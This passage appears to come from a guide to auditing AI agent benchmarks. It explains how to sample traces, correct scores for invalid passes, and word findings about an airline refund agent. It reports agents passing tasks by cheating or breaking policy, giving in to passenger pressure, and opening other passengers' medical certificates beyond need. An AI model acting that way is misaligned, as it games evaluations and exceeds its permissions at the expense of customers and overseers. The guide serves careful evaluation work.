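| The tests check too little | A requirement in the instructions that the finished work doesn't meet |
| The tests contradict the instructions | A step that the instructions forbid or that nothing in them explains |
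| The work is not good enough to use | Output that an experienced employee would send back |
| The agent gave in to pressure | An exception that the agent granted after the passenger argued for it |
| The agent did damage on the way | Any action outside its permissions or against the rules |

A pass on a faulty task can be a warning. A model could pass the task with the two spaces only by departing from its instructions, and an agent could pass some of the faulty airline tasks only by breaking the policy. The auditor should also read some failures, because only they will show a fault in a task that no model passes, or an agent that gives in to a passenger and is correctly marked wrong.

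The number of traces an auditor needs to read depends on how common the problem is. If 16% of passes involve cheating, a random sample of 20 passes has a 97% chance of including at least one that does (1 − 0.84²⁰). If only 0.3% do, she would need about 1,000 for a 95% chance. It would then be better to search all the traces for suspicious commands and web addresses, perhaps using a model whose error rates she has measured. If leaked examples are in every prompt, one trace is enough to find them.

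She can also use the sample to correct the score. Suppose an agent passes 240 of 300 cases. The auditor reads 60 of the passes and finds that 6 are invalid, which suggests about 24 invalid passes in total. She reads all 60 failures and finds that 15 were the test's fault and that the agent's decisions were correct. The corrected score is:

(240 − 24 + 15) / 300 = 77%

With a sample of 60 passes, the 95% interval for the share of invalid passes is about 4% to 21%, so the corrected score could be from 69% to 82%.

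### Wording the findings

Whitfill and colleagues follow their main result with a list of things they do not claim, including that agents lack the ability to pass a maintainer's review. This is a good habit for auditors, because a reader in a hurry may otherwise make the larger claim for them. Here are three findings on the refund agent that an auditor could defend. The first concerns the disputed refusal:

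> On 9 March, the agent refused claim 58213, citing a 14-day limit for medical certificates. The limit in force was 60 days and the certificate arrived after 20, so the refusal broke the airline's rules. An outdated rules page probably caused the error. The agent refused the claim in 98 of 100 replays with the old page and in 3 of 100 with the current one. We found no record of a supervisor's review and do not know whether one took place.

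The word "probably" applies only to the cause, because the documents establish the rest. Writing "The agent ignores the current rules" would blame the agent for what the search tool returned and extend a finding about one claim to all claims.

The next finding comes from the canary suite:

> We drew 100 rare and costly claims at random from the airline's records for January to March, changed the identifying details and submitted them as new claims. The agent decided 40 wrongly (95% interval: 30% to 50%). This result applies to version 4.1 of the model with version 31 of the prompt, and to claims similar to those in the records.

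The agent failed only 1 of the 200 routine claims in the same suite, so a headline such as "Refund agent wrong 40% of the time" would be badly misleading. The versions matter because the airline may have replaced the agent by the time anyone reads the report. The finding doesn't explain the 40 errors.

The last finding comes from reading passes:

The agent passed 439 canary claims, and we read the traces of 80 of them, chosen at random. In 4 of the 80 (5%; 95% interval: 1% to 12%), the agent opened another passenger's medical certificate before it reached the correct decision. None of the four letters contained information from those certificates. The suite contains a larger share of difficult claims than the agent's real work, so the rate on real claims may differ.

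The auditor checked only four letters, so she can't support the summary "no medical data leaked", which the airline might want to use. The agent may have copied details into the notes it keeps between claims, and she would need to read those notes to find out.
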